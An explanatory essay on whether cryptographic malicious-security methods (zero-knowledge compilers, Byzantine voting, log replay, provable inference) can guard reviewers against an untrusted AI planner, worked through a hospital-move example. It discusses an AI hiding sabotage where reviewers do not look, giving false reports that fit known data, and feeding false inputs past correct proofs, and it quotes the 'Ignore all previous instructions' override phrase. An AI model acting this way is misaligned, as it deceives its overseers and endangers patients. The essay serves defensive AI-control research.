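# Whether malicious-security techniques need a formal specification of honest behavior

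## What is malicious security, and why might AI plans lack what it needs?

In cryptography, a protocol has malicious security if it protects participants who follow it against others who cheat in any way they like. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1987 that this is possible for any function that several people might want to compute together, and companies now use such protocols in products. AI safety researchers would like similar protection against AI systems that may be working against their users. But cheating in cryptography means departing from a precisely stated protocol, and an AI system that draws up plans has no such protocol, only a task that people understand informally.

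### Parties, protocols and cheating

A protocol specifies which messages each participant, or party, sends, when it sends them, and how it computes them from the messages it has received. For example, suppose three firms want to hold a sealed-bid auction for a plot of land without an auctioneer. Each firm encrypts its bid and sends it to the other two, and then all three run a joint computation that reveals only the highest bid and who made it.

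A *semi-honest adversary* is a firm that follows every instruction but keeps all the messages it receives and studies them for hints of what its rivals offered. A *malicious adversary* may do anything, including sending garbage, stopping responding halfway or telling each rival something different. With some encryption schemes, it can turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into a valid encryption of $101 without learning the original figure, and so win by a dollar. Security against semi-honest adversaries doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that every firm follows the instructions.

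Malicious security covers every strategy available to a cheater, including those nobody has thought of yet. Roughly, it requires that a cheater can achieve only what it could also have achieved with an imaginary, incorruptible auctioneer, which cryptographers call the ideal functionality. A firm that bids ten times what the land is worth has not cheated, because the protocol lets each firm choose its bid.

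Researchers in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network, call arbitrary misbehavior a *Byzantine fault*. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, introduced the name. In it, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Loyal generals do what the algorithm prescribes, while traitors "may do anything they wish". A computer has a Byzantine fault if it behaves like a traitor, for instance by reporting different values to different neighbors, whether the cause is an attacker or a broken circuit. Without unforgeable signatures on their messages, the generals can reach agreement only when more than two-thirds of them are loyal. With three generals, a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander ordered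 a retreat, cannot tell which of the two is lying.

In a related branch of theory, an untrusted *prover* makes a claim and a *verifier*, usually the less powerful party, checks it. For example, to prove that 8,633 is not a prime number, the prover can send the factors 89 and 97, which the verifier multiplies. Such a system has *completeness* if the verifier accepts a true claim from a prover who follows the rules, and *soundness* if the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability whatever the prover does. Soundness is perfect in this example because no two whole numbers greater than one multiply to a prime. The verifier doesn't need to know how or why the prover found the factors.

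### A planner that knows more than its reviewers

Suppose an AI system has to plan the move of a hospital with 400 patients to a new building over one weekend. Real hospitals have made similar moves. Smith (2026), in *John Hunter Hospital's new emergency department opens as patient move begins*, reported on a two-day operation to move patients and clinical services at an Australian hospital. *Temporal variability analysis reveals biases in electronic health records* describes another hospital that moved 158 adult inpatients on a single day in February 2011, a week after moving its children and maternity patients.

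The plan has thousands of parts, including the order of the patients, the routes, the rosters, the drug stocks, and the time each ward's computers switch over. A group of doctors, nurses and engineers must approve it or send it back. Eric Drexler has proposed an arrangement like this, called "open agency", in which AI models propose plans, critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Arbitrarily capable models could fill any of these roles, so the planner may have considered far more possibilities than its reviewers can follow.

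The reviewers have to decide whether they are dealing with a fallible planner or a hostile one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the protocol but may produce unreliable outputs, from adversarial ones, which may depart from it arbitrarily. A fallible planner might forget that the lift in the east wing is too short for a bed. Spot checks have a fair chance of finding such mistakes, because where they occur does not depend on where the reviewers look. A hostile planner would put the flaw where the reviewers do not look and make the rest of the plan consistent with it.

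*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a medical example of a false report that fits the existing data. A designer knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients, and asks an AI how a new attribute, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, relates to the need for treatment. The smaller group contains exactly the patients who need it, but the AI reports that nobody in that group does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the designer knows, and no comparison with the existing data would expose it. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit. If a correct treatment counts as +1 and a mistaken one as −1, the average result is −0.6 per patient, against +0.4 with an honest report and 0 with no treatment. This is a worst case, in which the AI knows the full truth and wants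 to do harm.

Reviewers who cannot read the planner's intentions would therefore like a guarantee that does not depend on those intentions, which is why cryptography attracts people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a line of defense that treats the AI system as an untrusted insider and is meant to hold even if training has failed. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) start from the poor record of patching each attack after it appears: for 22 months, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was enough to override developers' instructions to OpenAI's models. They conclude that formal methods are essential where failure would be catastrophic.

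The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes the theory in its research agenda. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* describes oversight as a problem involving a trusted verifier with limited computing power and a stronger, untrusted prover. Its *Information Theory and Cryptography* calls for proofs of what monitoring can and cannot detect.

Other papers apply these techniques directly to AI. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running at least 3*f* + 1 AI modules side by side so that the group can outvote up to *f* bad ones. *AgentCrypt* (2025) treats the AI inside a database agent as an adversary that chooses everything the language model produces but cannot change the fixed checks on inputs and outputs. This threat model is clear because the checks are ordinary programs whose behavior has been specified exactly.

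### The objection

A malicious adversary is a party that may depart from the protocol in any way, so the definition is meaningless without a protocol. Nobody has specified what an honest planner does on learning that a ventilated patient's new room lacks a second oxygen outlet. Two honest and competent planners would produce different plans for the hospital, which might differ from each other far more than either differs from a sabotaged version of itself.

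Better detection would not fix this, because a theorem of malicious security has the form "whatever the cheater does, the outcome has property P", and without a P there is nothing to prove. This also looks like more than an oversight that someone could fix in a few weeks. The hospital turned to a capable AI because nobody could write out how to plan the move, and a complete account of honest planning would almost be a planner itself.

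Lamport and colleagues faced the same problem in the founding paper on Byzantine faults. They wanted the loyal generals to agree on a plan, and they wanted to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They called the second condition "hard to formalize", since it requires saying precisely what a bad plan is, and did not attempt it. Instead, they required that all loyal generals work from the same set of reports, and that each loyal general's report enter the set as he sent it. They argued that a majority vote is then enough for a choice between attack and retreat, because a few traitors can swing it only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, and in that case neither option could be called bad. This argument doesn't apply to a hospital move, which isn't a vote between two such options.

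Cryptographers who turn to AI today still have to assume the missing piece. As Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, explain, their field usually defines a tool by its algorithms, by how these behave when everyone runs them honestly, and by what an adversary cannot achieve. For general-purpose AI systems, they write, "neither correctness nor usefulness can be algorithmically defined". So they posit a predicate φ, a yes-or-no test that takes the prompt, the context and the result and returns "yes" when the result is acceptable. A system is *p*-complete if, with no adversary interfering, its result passes φ with probability at least *p*. An adversary wins by making the result fail φ, and its advantage is

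Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − *p*),

that is, how much more often the system fails under attack than the failure rate of 1 − *p* already allowed for. The mathematics works for any φ. For the hospital, φ would have to be a test for acceptable plans, and the definitions give no help in writing one.

Work on groups of AI agents often avoids the gap by defining honesty narrowly. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), an honest agent is one that follows the message protocol. Its answers may still be poor, but the proof requires them to stay within the range expected from a known probability distribution, and nobody has such a distribution for hospital plans. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that classical Byzantine methods assume deterministic, verifiable behavior, which language models do not provide.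 That seems too strong for the Byzantine generals, whose algorithm governs how they pass on their opinions but not how they form them. It does fit systems that find faults by comparing the outputs of several copies. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) says, more cautiously, that it is unclear how the classical guarantees carry over.

The most systematic evidence for the objection comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of AI agents' plans. It represents a plan as a sequence of actions π = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) and a safety property as a logical formula φ, so verification means deciding whether π satisfies φ. The review found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for a whole plan, and it identified obtaining φ as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning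 of plain-language descriptions in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases when translating them into a formal planning language. The exact figures may not hold up, since they come from a single benchmark and the review gave most of its main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

### What "specification" can mean

The objection conflates several things that people call a specification. The most demanding is a *behavior specification*, a step-by-step statement of what an honest participant does in every situation. For the hospital, it might begin by saying that the planner takes the wards in order from the simplest to move to the hardest, starts with the most stable patient in each ward, books the earliest free transport team, and holds the next three departures if a portable ventilator fails. It would have to continue until it covered every event of the weekend. Reviewers who had it could follow the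 same instructions themselves, and any difference between their result and the AI's plan would be a deviation in the full cryptographic sense.

A *result specification* is a precise test of whether an output is acceptable, however the planner arrived at it. Checking that 89 and 97 multiply to 8,633 is one example. For the hospital, it would be a program that accepts a finished plan only if, say, every patient reaches a suitably equipped bed by six on Sunday evening, no ward drops below its minimum of nurses, and the schedule survives each breakdown on an agreed list. Such a program is easy enough to write, but it is a result specification only if the hospital would be content with every plan that passes, including plans its staff would never have imagined.

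People can usually write only a *partial specification*, a precise condition that every acceptable plan meets but that some unacceptable plans meet too. For example, no ventilated patient may leave a ward until a working ventilator and a nurse are waiting at the new bed. This condition is also an *invariant* because it must hold throughout the move. A plan could meet it and still send all the senior nurses to the new building by Saturday noon, leaving 200 patients behind in the care of temporary staff.

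Even a modest condition can be wrong. *Mass intrahospital transport of the neonatal intensive care unit* describes a move that left 30 minutes between transfers of newborn babies. It would be natural to make that interval a rule, but the rule would exclude an earlier move elsewhere, in which a team transferred 16 newborns in 90 minutes. Those babies were less ill and had a shorter way to go, and the team reported unstable patients and equipment failures, so it is debatable whether its plan was good enough. If it was, the 30-minute rule is not a partial specification of moves like that one, because it rejects an acceptable plan.

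These written texts all differ from the *intended semantics* of the task, which is what the people who set it mean by it, whether or not they have written it down. The hospital's managers mean that a dying patient should not spend his last hours in a corridor, that families should be able to find their relatives on Sunday night, and that nobody should use the confusion to copy the medical records. They might never have thought to list these requirements, but they would recognize a breach of any of them if shown one. AISI warns that when a task has no uniquely verifiable solution, an AI system could choose a harmful answer from among many plausible ones, such as one that leaves an opening for a later attack. In the hospital, that would be a plan that meets every written condition but that the managers would have refused if they had understood it.

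## Where does the specification enter a malicious-security proof?

The standard definition of malicious security compares a real run of a protocol with an imaginary run in which a trusted party does all the computation. The definition must specify exactly what the trusted party computes, but contrary to the objection, it doesn't need to specify how a party that might cheat should behave. That specification comes in later, with the best-known method of building protocols that meet the definition.

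### The ideal world and the real world

*Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) gave the definition its standard form. In the imaginary run, or ideal world, each of the three firms bidding for the plot of land hands its bid to a trusted auctioneer. The auctioneer applies a fixed function *f*, which picks out the highest bid and its owner, and announces the result. A single adversary controls all the corrupted firms. It can only change their bids before they hand them over and do what it likes with the announcement afterwards.

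In the real world there is no auctioneer. The honest firms exchange messages according to a protocol π, while the adversary *A* sends whatever it likes in the name of the corrupted firms. At the end there is a record of what each honest firm takes the result to be, together with anything *A* chooses to output, which may include everything it saw. Call this record REAL(π, *A*, *x*), where *x* stands for the firms' original bids. The ideal world yields a record of the same kind, IDEAL(*f*, *S*, *x*), where *S* is the adversary in that world. The protocol securely computes *f* if for every real adversary *A* there is an ideal adversary *S* such that, for all bids *x*,

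REAL(π, *A*, *x*) ≈ IDEAL(*f*, *S*, *x*).

In the most common version, ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two records apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

Cryptographers call *S* the simulator, and most of the work in a security proof goes into building it. The simulator usually runs *A* as a subroutine and sends it invented messages in the honest firms' names. It determines *A*'s effective bid from the replies, submits that bid to the auctioneer, and then completes the invented conversation to match the announcement. The simulator never receives the honest firms' losing bids. If *A*'s output still looks the same as after a real run, then the real messages gave *A* no usable information about those bids beyond what the announcement reveals. The honest firms also get the same result in both worlds, so *A* can influence that result only through its choice of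 bid.

A protocol that lets a cheater outbid its rival by exactly a dollar every time fails this test. In the ideal world, the simulator must submit a bid before it receives any information about the rival's, so it cannot outbid the rival by exactly a dollar for every possible rival bid.

The definition therefore fixes *f* exactly but leaves open what the corrupted firms do. It mentions π, but π governs only the honest firms, because *A* replaces the program of every firm it controls. For two parties, *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Goldreich, 1998) explicitly requires at least one to follow the program in π and allows the other to run any efficient program.

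Suppose the hospital's reviewers are one party, the planner is the other, and only the planner is under suspicion. The theorem would then need *f* and a program for the reviewers that covers what they ask for, what they check and when they send a plan back. People can write such a program. The hospital would also want some planner to be able to get a plan through, since reviewers who reject everything are perfectly secure but useless. But nobody would have to compare the actual planner with that one. So malicious security can be meaningful even if nobody has written down how an honest planner behaves.

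The same difficulty arises in specifying *f*. Cohen's *Secure Multiparty Computation* describes the functionality as "the code of the trusted party". A trusted party for the hospital would take in the patient list, the rosters and the floor plans and return a plan, so its code would be an ideal planner. A function is also the strictest kind of result specification, because it allows only one right output for each set of inputs, or one right probability distribution if it is randomized, whereas the hospital would accept any of a great many plans.

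Canetti mentions that many cryptographic tasks do not require a predefined function, only that the inputs and outputs satisfy a given relation. A relation can accept many different plans for the same hospital. Result checkers, which test a finished output, rely on such a relation, but someone still has to define it.

### Making a cheater follow the program

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *How to Play Any Mental Game*, showed how to turn protocols secure against semi-honest adversaries into protocols secure against malicious ones. Cryptographers call this method the GMW compiler. Its basic idea is that each party proves at every step that it computed its messages as the protocol prescribes (Lindell 2015, *Security against Malicious Adversaries*).

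The compiler uses two tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A *commitment* works like a locked box. A party computes *c* = Com(*x*; *s*) from a value *x* and a random string *s*, then sends *c*. The recipient learns nothing about *x* from *c*, and the sender cannot later open the box to show a different value. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Such proofs exist for every statement of the form "there is a secret value that passes this test", as long as a computer can run the test quickly.

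Orlandi and Scholl (2023), in *Oblivious Transfer (Active Security)*, use a small example to show what the proofs have to cover. Bob has two messages, and Alice may read one of them without telling Bob which. She sends him two public keys, and he encrypts one message under each. She is supposed to make one key in the ordinary way, which also gives her the matching secret key, and the other by a special method that gives her no secret key. If she makes both in the ordinary way, she can read both messages, and Bob can't detect this by inspecting the keys because the two kinds look alike.

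Bob might ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the special method, run on some random string, produces one of the two keys. Alice can still cheat by making both keys in the ordinary way and then working backwards to a string from which the special method would have produced one of them. So Bob must help choose her random string, also called her coins. Alice commits to one string, Bob sends her another, and she must use the combination of the two, which only she knows.

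Even this is not enough for every protocol. If the two of them run the exchange twice with the same messages, Alice can ask for one message the first time and the other the second. So she also has to commit to her choice at the start.

The general compiler follows the same order. Each party commits to its input, the parties generate coins for one another, and each party ends up committed to coins that it could not choose. Then the protocol proper begins. Suppose that a party has committed to its input in *c*₁ and to its coins in *c*₂, that *T* is the list of messages it has received so far, and that it now sends the message *m*. In the form given in MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography*, a lecture course, it must prove in zero knowledge that there exist an input *x*, coins *r* and random strings *s* and *t* such that

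- *c*₁ = Com(*x*; *s*),
- *c*₂ = Com(*r*; *t*), and
- *m* = Next(*x*, *r*, *T*).

The protocol's next-message function, Next, takes a party's input, its coins and the messages it has received, and returns the message that the party must send under the protocol. The other party knows *c*₁, *c*₂, *T* and *m*, while *x*, *r*, *s* and *t* remain secret. In the original paper's words, the sender proves that the message is "what he should have sent being honest".

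The specification enters in the third line, through Next, which is the code of one particular protocol. The lines about commitments are the same for an auction, an election or a game of poker. Without the third line, a party would prove only that its commitments contain something, and could then send any message it liked. Replacing the line with "and *m* is a sensible thing to send" would not work, because a zero-knowledge proof needs a test that a computer can run. The compiler therefore requires a complete behavior specification, which determines the next message for every input, sequence of coins and history.

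The compiler does not, however, require *f*. Goldreich notes that it works on the code of a protocol and "does not refer to this functionality", so it will enforce a flawed program just as it would a correct one. Goldreich proves in general that a cheater in the compiled protocol can do no more than a party who picks an input at the start, follows the original program with properly random coins, and perhaps stops early. Showing that the original program computes *f* and keeps the inputs private requires a separate proof.

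When most of the parties are honest, the compiler uses the code a second time, to deal with a cheater who cannot get a false message accepted and may go silent instead. In the version by Goldreich and colleagues, each party must share out its input and coins among the others in advance. If a party goes silent, the others reconstruct its input and coins and compute its remaining messages themselves, which they can do only because they have its program.

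Rosulek, in *Must you know the code of f to securely compute f?*, studied whether parties need to read a function's code or only to be able to run it. In this model, the parties can call the function as a subroutine but cannot look inside it, and they must use the same protocol for every function in a large class. Suppose Alice wants to prove in zero knowledge that a value is an output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Rosulek showed that no single protocol of this kind works for all one-way functions, even with a trusted setup. However, parties can securely compute some functions related to blind signatures, in which someone signs a message without seeing it, using only calls to those functions, even though nobody could reconstruct the code from the answers. Rosulek also gave a variant of the GMW compiler for classes of functions where the necessary proofs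 exist.

So secure computation does not always require readable code. But the subroutine in these results is still a function with exactly one correct output for each input, and the hospital has no such subroutine for honest planning.

The objection therefore applies in full to the GMW compiler. The program Next would have to return the next line of an honest plan for any set of patients, any coins and any comments from the reviewers. If the hospital had that program and none of its inputs were secret, the reviewers would not need zero-knowledge proofs, because they could rerun the program and compare its output with the hospital's plan.

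An AI planner is also a program, so its neural network could take the place of Next. The proof would then show that the reviewers received the network's true output for the committed input, which would protect them against an operator who tampers with its answers. It would not protect them against a network that learned in training to sabotage its plans, because a proof that the network ran correctly is no evidence that the plan is safe.

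### False inputs and harmful outputs

Even if someone wrote the missing program, a party could still do harm without breaking any rule. Goldreich lists three things that no two-party protocol can prevent. A party may refuse to take part, enter with an input other than its real one, or stop early, for instance as soon as it has its own result. Goldreich's ideal world permits all three, because no protocol could meet a definition that forbade them. The guarantee that an attacker gains nothing beyond what the ideal world allows therefore protects only against harms that the ideal world rules out.

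False inputs matter most for a planner. If two people use a secure protocol to find out which of them earns more, either can enter an enormous salary, then follow every instruction and be declared the higher earner. Goldreich writes that "there is no way to talk of the correct input to the protocol". Goldreich and colleagues raised the same problem in 1987 and adopted a convention to deal with it. Each party first announces an encryption of its input, and the encrypted value counts as its input, so the mathematics doesn't refer to the person's actual salary.

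A planner can lie in its premises in the same way. Suppose the hospital has an agreed program that turns time estimates into a schedule, and the planner supplies the estimates and proves that it ran the program correctly. The bed lift takes ten minutes for a round trip with one patient, so it can move six patients an hour. The planner enters six minutes, and the program books ten patients an hour. Four hours later, 16 patients who should have moved are still waiting. The proof would have passed because every step of the computation was correct. In the medical example by Fudenberg and Liang, the designer also reasons correctly from a false report.

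A partial remedy exists when the other parties can verify an input. Goldreich notes that one can then build protocols in which a party must either use its true input or stay out. For example, a trusted source might sign the data and the protocol might check the signature. A hospital engineer could time the lift and sign the figure. But if the hospital uses the planner because the planner's estimates are more accurate than the staff's, nobody could sign its estimate of how likely a particular patient is to get worse on the way.

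The definition also gives some protection against false inputs that nobody can verify, because a cheater has to choose its input without knowing the honest parties' inputs. Reviewers could apply the same idea by making the planner commit to all its estimates before it learns which ones they will measure. The planner could still lie, but it would not know which estimates it could falsify without being checked.

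The output can also be harmful. If two people securely compute the average of their salaries, the protocol reveals only the average, but each can double it and subtract their own salary to get the other's. Secure computation protects the process but does not ensure that the result is safe to reveal. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, therefore treat choosing a function that is safe to compute as a separate problem from computing it securely.

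If the hospital's timetable lists one patient from the secure ward at two o'clock with a police escort, it reveals confidential information, however securely the planner produced it. The same gap affects safety. If the agreed function minimizes the total time of the move, the security theorem still holds when the fastest plan leaves the sickest patients until the night shift. An ideal functionality contains only the requirements that people wrote into it, and the theorem cannot identify the ones they left out.

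### Security as a list of properties

Cryptographers do not always define security through a trusted party. Cohen contrasts that approach with property-based definitions, which list what a protocol must achieve, and gives Byzantine agreement as an example. In the usual modern version of that problem, each participant starts with a proposed value and the honest ones must settle on a common value, whatever the traitors do. The list has three items:

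- *Agreement*: all honest participants decide on the same value.
- *Validity*: if all honest participants start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- *Termination*: every honest participant eventually decides.

Each requirement rules out a trivial solution that the other two allow. Participants who always choose "yes" satisfy agreement and termination, participants who each keep their own value satisfy validity and termination, and participants who never decide satisfy agreement and validity.

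The list doesn't define a function from proposals to decisions or describe how a traitor behaves. Only the honest participants have a program. A theorem of this kind has the form "whatever the cheater does, the outcome has property P", where P can be much weaker than a full description of the right outcome.

These conditions are weak enough to let a traitor choose the outcome. Suppose that four ward managers, one of them a traitor, have to agree on when to start the move. The honest managers propose seven, eight and nine in the morning, and the traitor proposes three. If the honest managers all settle on three o'clock, they have met every condition on the list. They have decided, they agree, and validity does not apply because their own proposals differed. A protocol designer can add a condition to rule this out, but only after thinking of the case.

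Lindell and Pinkas distrust lists of requirements because a list may omit an important one, especially as different applications have different requirements. They also think a definition should be simple enough for anyone to see that it rules out every attack. Canetti gives an example in which two natural requirements fail to rule out an obvious fault. Alice and Bob each have one bit and want to compute the exclusive-or, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Alice sends her bit to Bob, and Bob announces the result.

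The protocol is secret enough, because each of them could work out the other's bit from the result anyway. It is also correct, in that the announced result always fits Alice's bit and some bit Bob could have contributed. But Bob can decide the outcome. To get a 0, he claims to have the same bit as Alice. In the ideal world he would have to hand over his bit before seeing hers, so if she chose hers by tossing a coin, the result would be 0 only half the time. No simulator can make it 0 every time, so the protocol does not meet the ideal-world definition.

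One could repair the list by requiring the parties to choose their inputs independently. Canetti thought continuing this way would be difficult and error-prone, if possible at all.

Definitions with a trusted party have also needed repairs. The MIT course gives the example of a task in which Alice should receive a random number and Bob should receive nothing. In a faulty protocol, Alice picks the number herself and sends it to Bob. An earlier definition accepted this protocol because it treated what Bob sees separately from what Alice outputs, and a simulator can easily invent a random number for Bob. The flaw shows only when the two are considered together, because Bob's number is always the same as Alice's.

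*Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* (Goldwasser and Lindell, 2005) cites a proof that Byzantine agreement with digital signatures cannot remain secure when several copies run at once and more than a third of the participants are corrupt. Canetti's theorem about combining protocols covers only subprotocols that run one at a time.

Experience with cryptography is therefore a reason to be careful with lists, but it doesn't rule them out. Goldreich and colleagues defined security against semi-honest adversaries by listing three properties, agreement, correctness and privacy, and their constructions came more than a decade before Canetti's definition. They had an advantage over the hospital because they knew exactly which function they wanted to compute and were unsure only how to define computing it securely.

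The hospital could prove that its rule for ventilated patients holds whatever the planner does, without an ideal functionality or a script for the planner. The objection therefore does not rule out such a theorem. But the hospital would have no protection against harms missing from its list. A trusted party avoids that problem only to the extent that its designers have already decided everything it should do.

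## Can a reference program or a majority of copies stand in for a formal specification?

Engineers who run large networks rarely have a formal specification of their software. They can catch a misbehaving machine by comparing it with a trusted copy of the program it should be running, or with other machines doing the same job. Both methods work against arbitrary misbehavior, and neither seems to require a written account of honest behavior.

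### Replaying a signed log

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that detects Byzantine faults "without requiring a formal specification". Each computer, or node, logs everything it receives and sends. Other nodes, called its witnesses, check the log by running the same program on the same inputs.

They illustrate it with a toy protocol in which a server has 10 units of storage to lend. A client asks for *k* units, and the server grants the request if at least *k* are free. Otherwise the request waits until other clients release enough. Suppose Alice gets 5 units and Carol asks for 8 while Alice is still using hers. An honest server would make Carol wait, but a faulty one grants her request and so has allocated 13 units when it has only 10. Neither client can detect this alone, because each has received a message that an honest server might have sent.

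The log makes the lie detectable. For each entry *k*, the server computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice fits only one content:

*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ)).

Here *s*ₖ is the entry's sequence number, *t*ₖ its type (such as "sent" or "received"), *c*ₖ its content, and ‖ means the items are joined end to end. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so a signature on the latest fingerprint commits the server to its whole log up to that point. The server must attach such a signature to every message, and the clients forward the signatures to the witnesses.

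The witnesses then request the log, start their own copy of the server program with 10 free units, and feed it the recorded requests. Their copy grants Alice 5 units and keeps Carol waiting, but the log contains a grant of 8. An honest server would have done what the copy did, so the difference proves that the server is faulty. Anyone who doubts the witnesses can repeat the test on the signed log.

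The server can't hide the fault by inserting a message in which Alice releases her units before Carol's grant, because an entry for a received message must include the sender's signature, which the server cannot forge. It could also keep one log for Alice and another for Carol, each flawless, but the witnesses have signatures from both clients and demand a single unbroken log that contains both fingerprints. If the server refuses to answer, the other nodes can't prove that it is faulty, since a slow network would look the same, but they can stop dealing with it until it responds.

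### What replay assumes

PeerReview can do without a formal specification because it uses a reference program instead. Haeberlen and colleagues call this program an "implicit specification". It is a complete behavior specification because it determines the response to every sequence of inputs. Engineers don't have to write the same thing again in mathematics, which would be a lot of work for a complex system. However, the program's bugs become part of the standard, and a node that avoids one of them counts as faulty. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel also point out in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that the results are reliable only if the checking node has a valid copy of the program, for instance one signed by a trusted authority.

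The program must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, or an honest node could fail the comparison. Each faulty node must also have at least one correct witness, since faulty witnesses could withhold their findings. PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected a correct node. That is too late if a cash machine has already paid out the money, but the reviewers of a hospital plan could finish their checks before the first patient moves.

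Replay cannot detect false inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The station's program may have processed the false reading correctly, so detecting the error would take readings from nearby stations or a satellite image. The same limitation let a planner misstate the speed of the bed lift.

They also distinguish the letter of a protocol from its spirit. In a storage network where users declare how much space they will contribute, someone who declares zero and stores files on everyone else's disks defeats the network's purpose, but replay will find no fault if the protocol allows zero. The toy protocol can also deadlock, with nodes waiting for one another forever, and adding PeerReview does not prevent this. Designers could set a minimum contribution, or change the protocol so that honest nodes never deadlock. Replay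 could then catch whoever breaks the new rule, but only after someone has noticed the problem and written that rule. A planner allowed to postpone any patient's transfer for clinical reasons could postpone all of them, and its log would still match the reference program.

### What would the planner's reference program be?

The hospital might already own a simple scheduling program that moves the wards in a fixed order. Its staff could use that program as a reference, but replay would treat every difference from its output as a fault, including improvements.

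The only program that produces the AI system's plans is the AI model itself. Reviewers could rerun it on the same inputs and compare the results, but even this is hard because computers round their sums. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order depends partly on how busy the machine is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which someone ran one prompt through the same model 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next word, and got 80 different outputs.

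To address this, they specify as much of the computation as possible: the model's architecture and weights (the numbers learned in training), the numerical precision, the settings for choosing words at random, and the seed of the random number generator. The verifier then reruns the model with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens, the words and word fragments a model produces, match exactly. For the rest, the verifier measures how far the provider's choice was from its own, and compares the average with a threshold set using runs on trusted hardware. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly distinguished the original models from cheaper versions whose weights had only four bits of precision.

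Other systems remove the variation altogether. *EigenAI* (2026) makes the computation bit-for-bit reproducible, so an equality check can settle a dispute. *Verde* (2025) uses reproducible computation to let a referee decide between parties who disagree about a result, provided at least one of them is honest.

Cryptographic proofs can replace the rerun. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and later prove that this model produced a given response. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it works on a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing the proof takes roughly 72 times as much computing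 as ordinary use of the model.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system, which proves a whole sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. To do this, Solberg had to replace the model's rounded arithmetic with an exactly defined function on whole numbers. The two versions agree on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The proof doesn't apply to the original, so a provider who wants to prove its responses must serve the whole-number version. Verified inference therefore does depend on a very strict specification of behavior, but that specification covers how to run the model and contains nothing about hospitals.

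Such a proof would still be valuable to the reviewers. Suppose they have tested a model on 50 past moves and found no sabotage. The proof would show that the same model wrote the new plan, rather than a cheaper or altered substitute. It would give them no evidence about whether a model that behaved well on past moves would behave well on a real one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which describes a related design, excludes from its guarantee both a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short and the truth of what external tools report to it. A planner that deliberately skipped the analysis of Saturday night's staffing would still be running exactly as specified.

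### Letting copies vote

In *state machine replication*, several machines run the same deterministic program and receive the same requests in the same order. If one machine returns a different answer, the rest outvote it. Agreement among the copies serves as the standard, so nobody has to compare the answer with a specification. Outvoting *f* faulty machines generally takes 3*f* + 1 copies (four if one is faulty), which is the number deVadoss and Artzt proposed for AI modules. Detecting a fault takes only *f* + 1 copies (two if one is faulty), because at least one of them is correct and its answer will differ from any wrong one.

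Agreement is evidence of correctness only if the machines fail independently. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend different operating systems, different application software and separate power supplies so that the machines have no weakness in common. If the hospital ran four copies of one AI model with the same seed, and that model had learned to sabotage plans, all four would produce the same sabotaged plan and the vote would be unanimous. Replication would still protect the hospital against an intruder who took over one of the four machines.

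An obvious response is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write their own programs from the same requirements and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The teams should make different mistakes, so the majority should be right even when one program is wrong.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all used the same written requirements but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted into the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

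Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 if the failures had been independent. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and some inputs were hard enough that different mistakes affected the same cases. The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that nobody should calculate a system's reliability as though its versions failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless.

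Here too, agreement between programs did not replace the specification, because all the programmers had the same written requirements, which already determined the correct output for each input. If the requirements had been wrong, 27 programs that followed them perfectly would have agreed on the wrong answer.

### Errors that language models share

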